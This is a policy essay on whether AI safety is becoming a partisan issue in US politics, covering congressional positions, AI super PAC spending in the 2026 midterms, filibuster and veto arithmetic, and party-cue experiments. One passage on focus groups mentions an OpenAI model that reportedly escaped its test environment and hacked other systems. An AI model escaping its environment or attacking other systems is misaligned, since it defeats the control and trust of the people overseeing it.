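On September 29, 2026, AI company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. His administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The commitments are voluntary, but Trump called them "morally binding", according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of Newsweek's coverage. Deadlines followed on December 3. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

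The administration's request for outside audits suggests that Republicans do not simply oppose AI safety. People who worry about severe harm from AI commonly ask for such audits, and the administration did so even though its vice president had dismissed the subject in Paris. The request is consistent with the state survey, in which most Republicans wanted some government oversight but only a minority wanted it to be formal. A company that broke its voluntary promise would embarrass the president and perhaps lose his favor, but it would not break the law. No vote in Congress has yet tested whether Republicans would make the same audits compulsory.

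### Where members of Congress stand

In mid-2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS tried to sort every member of Congress by their view of AI. She found enough public statements and sponsored bills to classify 256 members, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans, as generally positive, generally critical or mixed. She then emailed all members to ask whether they agreed with her classifications. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and she changed some labels in response.

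Nearly 70% of the Republicans counted as positive and under 15% as critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and under 15% positive. This split is much wider than the one polls find among voters on AI risk or regulation, and it resembles the early history of climate policy, when politicians divided before voters did. Mathur calls the method subjective, and it combines several questions. A member could count as positive for wanting faster permits for AI infrastructure, or as critical for wanting to preserve state regulation. A member who wanted both more power plants and mandatory testing of AI models would be hard to classify.

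A Newsweek scorecard rated each sitting member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) in five categories. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and the economy, and national security. Party predicted a member's position only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, which includes competition with China, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4, according to a *Media Monitor* summary.

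Part of the party divide that NOTUS found is probably a divide over data centers. But Newsweek's averages may make the parties look closer than they are. NOTUS left out members who had said too little to classify, while Newsweek rated everyone. Members with thin records may have received ratings near the middle, pulling the two parties' averages together.

Concern about catastrophe is closer to what AI safety policy addresses. In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe used AI models to collect and score public statements by members of Congress for *What Washington says about AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work.) He found no obvious partisan split in who took the prospect of AGI seriously. The 21 members he lists include ten Republicans, ten Democrats and one independent, Bernie Sanders. But he describes nine of the Democrats as at least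 somewhat concerned about safety, compared with at most four of the Republicans. Five of the other Republicans worried only about losing a race with China. The scores are noisy, and Roe found no substantial statements from 151 members.

Many more members have since spoken up. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading, and Amram checked nearly all of the Senate grades but fewer of the House grades. The total does not show that the parties agree, because all 42 senators could in principle belong to one party.

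### Dissenters in each party

Some Republicans want binding rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri, whom Roe counts among the members most worried about safety, has argued that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of advanced models before release. Hawley's populism leads him to distrust technology companies more than he distrusts regulation. Nathaniel Moran of Texas instead combines concern about safety with a strong focus on China.

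Democrats are divided too, partly because AI brings investment and campaign money. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent severe harm from the largest AI models. In his veto message, he pointed out how many leading AI companies were based in the state. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the House, had also opposed the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that relies on transparency and incident reporting.

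Mathur found the same unease when she emailed Democratic offices. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, and anxious staff contacted her to say the label was too simple. Dave Min of California had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress ignored the challenges AI creates, then sent her a statement praising AI's "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was *very* positive. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told her that the AI industry's election spending affects members of Congress. Some Democrats share the Republican worry about China.

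### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

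It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money paid for campaigning. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* says the company's $20 million donation to Public First Action could legally fund only education and public awareness. It also says nobody had disclosed who was funding the affiliated super PACs, which had spent $3.48 million by then.

Each network had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so neither tied its cause to one party. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

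In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan adds that most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost.

Other tallies of the money should be read with care because they include spending by the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by November 4. But crypto accounted for about $170 million of the spending, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), so the record reflects crypto's spending more than AI's. White also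 found that the two industries' super PACs won every race their candidates were going to win anyway, so an overall success rate is meaningless.

The spending may even have backfired on its donors. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry-backed groups were making AI a more visible issue for voters. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that by late October the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

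### The Democratic victory

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters on its scorecard, but most Republicans are boosters by one measure or another. If the share were 70%, as in the NOTUS count, a random group of 15 Republicans would include ten or eleven boosters on average, and 13 could easily be chance.

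The results were a poor return on Leading the Future's money, and Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans backed by Public First also did badly, which suggests that being a Republican in 2026 mattered more than a candidate's position on AI.

Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, mainly about money. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won after accusing Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires" to get a data center built. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption". Democrats have good reason to run against data centers again, but their victory, like the local ballot measures, is weak evidence of support for AI safety policy.

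## Would a partisan split damage AI safety policy, and could it be avoided?

A partisan split would make a strong federal AI safety law harder to pass and easier to repeal. Such a law would still be possible, and Democrats' interest in AI may be the reason Congress takes up the issue at all. But until January 2029, Democrats need either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes to enact one.

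### The argument for keeping AI safety out of party politics

People who work on AI safety have made this argument in several forms. It usually rests on four claims:

1. A lasting federal law usually needs votes from both parties.
2. An issue identified with one party loses the other party's votes.
3. That identification is hard to undo.
4. Advanced AI may arrive too soon to wait for a friendlier party to take power.

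If all four are true, one party could come to oppose safety rules as part of its identity and then hold power when the country most needs those rules. Gun control took roughly this course. Americans treated it mainly as a question about crime until 1977, when hard-liners took over the National Rifle Association and made gun rights a conservative cause.

### The votes a federal law needs

Senators who oppose a bill can keep debate going indefinitely, a tactic called a filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 votes, even if some of the 100 senators are absent. Congress can override a presidential veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives if everyone votes.

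Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote on the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. A day later, NPR still listed uncalled races (Pratz, Mukherjee and Jones, 2026, *These are the races in the House and Senate*). In an early Associated Press count, Democrats had flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen Republican House districts (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They had 47 senators (including two allied independents) and 215 representatives after the 2024 election, so those gains would bring them to about 54 and 240 if they lost none of their own seats.

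| Democratic seats | Republican senators needed to end a filibuster | Republican senators needed to override a veto | Republican representatives needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 senators, 261 representatives | 4 | 11 | 29 |
| 54 senators, 240 representatives | 6 | 13 | 50 |

These figures assume that every Democrat supports the bill. Four or six Republican senators is not many, and Josh Hawley has already sponsored a bill that would require federal testing. If Trump would sign it, a law could pass while most Republicans opposed it. Overriding a veto would require at least a quarter of Republican senators to vote against him. Congress overrode only one of his ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defense bill. A partisan split would therefore do the most damage if Trump opposed the bill.

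Some measures need only a simple majority in the Senate, mainly through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that limits debate to 20 hours. Under its Byrd rule, senators can strike a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Congress could probably use reconciliation to fund a testing office or tax AI chips, but not to make companies test their models or report incidents. Republicans faced the same limit in 2025, when they rewrote their moratorium on state AI laws as a condition on federal broadband money. The president can still veto a reconciliation bill.

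The Senate also confirms or rejects nominees by simple majority. Bracy (2026) points out in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that control of committees brings the power to issue subpoenas. Democrats can therefore question AI companies under oath without Republican help. They could also abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills, as earlier majorities did for nominations, but a later Republican majority could then repeal an AI law just as easily.

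### What happened to the climate law

Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, through reconciliation in August 2022. No Republican voted for it. It passed the Senate 51–50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and the House 220–207.

So a party can pass a major law alone, even on a partisan issue, if it holds both chambers and the White House, almost none of its members defect, and the law fits the procedure. The act relied on tax credits and spending and imposed few requirements. Democrats had planned to pay power companies that switched to clean electricity and fine those that lagged, but dropped the idea when one of their own senators, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, objected. An AI law on the same model might subsidize safety research and leave testing voluntary.

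Keeping the law was harder. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure, and another tie-breaking vote, to cut back much of it. They ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects. Most of the factory investment the law encouraged had gone to Republican districts, and in 2024 eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal all the energy credits. But only two House Republicans voted against the final bill. Credits for nuclear power and carbon capture, which Republicans already liked, largely survived.

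A testing requirement might last longer than a tax credit because repealing it, like passing it, would take 60 votes in the Senate. But a hostile administration could still leave the testing office understaffed or decline to enforce the rules.

Some party-line laws last. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without Republican support, and it survived a 2017 repeal attempt by one Senate vote. By then, millions of people relied on it for health insurance. AI safety rules would have no such constituency, because hardly anyone would notice a disaster that testing had prevented.

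If the most dangerous period for AI comes soon, the case for insisting on a lasting law is also weaker. The climate law stood largely intact for almost three years, and an AI law that lasted as long could provide much of its benefit before anyone repealed it. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the risks "are not waiting for the next election". But Democrats cannot repeat the party-line approach of 2022 until they win the presidency as well as Congress, so anyone who expects severe danger before 2029 needs Republican help.

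### How complete and lasting a split would be

Even on very partisan issues, some measures win votes from both parties. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Texas, 15 of the 50 Republican senators voted for a modest gun safety law. That September, weeks after every Republican had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act, 21 Republican senators voted to ratify a treaty that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American manufacturers wanted the treaty because they were ready to sell the replacements. An issue loses many votes when it becomes identified with one party, but narrow measures can still pass, especially with industry support.

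Opinions about AI may also be easier to reverse than opinions about climate change. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion through daily surveys, shows that Republicans' average support for developing AI was higher than Democrats' from December 2024, the month after Republicans won the White House and Congress. It suggests that people may be keener on a powerful technology when their own party is in charge. That fits the swap in trust in government that Pew found. But AI safety policy would still be at risk of repeal if the parties kept trading places on the issue.

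### What a party can do for an issue

An issue that neither party adopts can be neglected. Congressional leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they have little reason to spend scarce time on one that voters mildly favor and will soon forget. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who warns that AI regulation could go the way of social media regulation. Years of debate about social media after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress, which left the job mainly to judges and juries. Despite bipartisan anger, the House let the Kids Online Safety Act die without a vote after the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024.

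Democrats now have a reason to push AI up the agenda. Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that the party is making anxiety about AI a rallying cry for the next presidential race.

Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, the bill she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI labs, require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. Trahan writes that the original once felt like the most supporters could hope for from a Republican Congress. If she is right, the need for Republican support made the original bill weaker, and the Democratic victory has already produced a stronger proposal.

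Hashim expects Congress to go further in early 2027 and pass a law requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat will embolden Republicans to break with Trump, that AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid upsetting the new Congress, and that Trump might then sign a bill he would have rejected a year earlier.

The victory probably does make a strong law more likely, but Hashim's timetable looks optimistic. Republicans who lose in a bad year for the party mostly hold competitive seats. Those who remain tend to hold safer seats, where a primary challenger loyal to Trump is a bigger threat than a Democrat.

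### Where AI differs from climate change

It should be harder to organize one party against AI safety rules than against climate policy. Fossil fuel companies shared an interest in resisting limits on emissions, but AI companies disagree about regulation, and in 2026 they and their investors funded both sides of the campaign over it. Safety rules also fall mostly on a few large developers, while a carbon tax raises prices for almost everyone.

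But support from AI companies can put some conservatives off. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, Doescher (2026) accuses Democrats of following AI company leaders who had asked to be regulated. Not all conservative commentators agree with her. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, an article in The American Conservative, Nicastro (2026) calls a political response to AI increasingly urgent.

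Republican voters also want rules for AI. In a University of Maryland survey, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favored requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use. This agreement may not last, because the parties' voters were also about equally worried about global warming in 1990, before they divided over it. Jacobson and colleagues attribute early agreement on AI partly to a lack of established partisan cues, and politicians have since provided some.

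AI's effect on jobs could also become a partisan issue. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how they expected AI to affect jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs already differed by party. The survey covered economic effects, not catastrophic risks, so it bears on AI safety policy only if politicians bundle the two.

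### Experiments on party cues and AI

The best test would be to tell randomly chosen people that Democrats or Republicans support a particular AI safety rule, then measure how much their own support changes. The experiments below come close to this.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They described to each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for data centers' power plants. They then asked whether the position made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Voters in both parties rewarded candidates who supported liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best, voters also penalized Republican candidates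 who supported limiting state AI regulation, and Toscano and Stone warn of "large political penalties" there. Republican candidates in other states faced no such penalty.

This experiment measures how a position affects opinions of a candidate, but the worry about polarization is that a party's position will affect opinions of a rule. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge.

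*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in the United States and six other countries. Respondents generally preferred proposals that put safety before innovation, gave control to governments rather than companies, and set international rather than national rules, but the proposals did not name a party. The party did vary in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), but respondents were told that Democratic or Republican candidates had used AI deceptively, which tests reactions to a party's misconduct rather than to its policy.

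Experiments on other subjects suggest that party labels would affect public support for AI safety policy. When Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement, support fell significantly among people who learned that their own party opposed it or that the other party backed it. But Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found across three experiments that people followed their party significantly less when they also learned that lobbyists or donors were behind its position. The same could happen with AI, where both sides' donors are easy to identify. Republicans may discount their leaders' case for light regulation when they hear that AI investors want it, and Democrats may discount their leaders' case for safeguards when they hear that Anthropic funds the campaign for them.

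### Proposed ways to avoid a split

If people take cues from their own side, conservatives should be the ones to make the case to conservatives. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to do this (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The theory is sound, but there is little direct evidence for it. Toscano and Stone found that 44% of voters agreed with a warning about AI from Hawley and 32% with praise of it from Marc Andreessen, but they removed the speakers' names, so the result doesn't show whether the messenger mattered. The approach also gives up some control over the message, because a conservative who opposes AI for threatening families or workers may have no interest in testing models for dangerous abilities.

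Campaigners can also choose arguments that avoid existing party disputes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, known as the Hugging Face incident after an AI company. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but gives no figure. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not account for the whole effect.

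Conservatives in those groups were more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation". Wording matters in larger samples too. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it, and was lowest for testing for national security.

Avoiding party disputes can mean losing allies. Leaving out racial discrimination, as Idaho's legislators did, gives civil rights groups less reason to help. Engagious recommends opening with present problems, including data centers. This may persuade audiences in both parties, but bringing up data centers ties AI safety to the AI issue that most divides politicians.

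Narrow rules have the best record in Congress. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which criminalizes publishing intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House 409 to 2. A narrow AI safety law might require only incident reports. These would provide more evidence like the Hugging Face story, but only after incidents had happened. Legislators who settle for such a law also risk losing the public pressure that might have helped them pass mandatory testing.

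States can act without waiting for the federal government. Trahan points out that Illinois has become the first state to require annual independent safety audits of the leading AI labs, and that California will soon certify evaluators. She also notes that many of the world's top AI companies have stayed in California since its law took effect in January. But states cannot control chip exports, and Congress can override their laws.

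The states furthest ahead on AI safety law are Democratic, which may make AI safety look like a Democratic cause. Republican states could correct that impression, but Politico reports that an AI "bill of rights" backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, failed, and that the Trump administration told Utah Republicans it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. But state laws give Democrats something to trade, since many Republicans want federal law to preempt them. If Democrats accept preemption in exchange for a federal standard, and a later administration declines to enforce that standard, the states could not regulate in its place.
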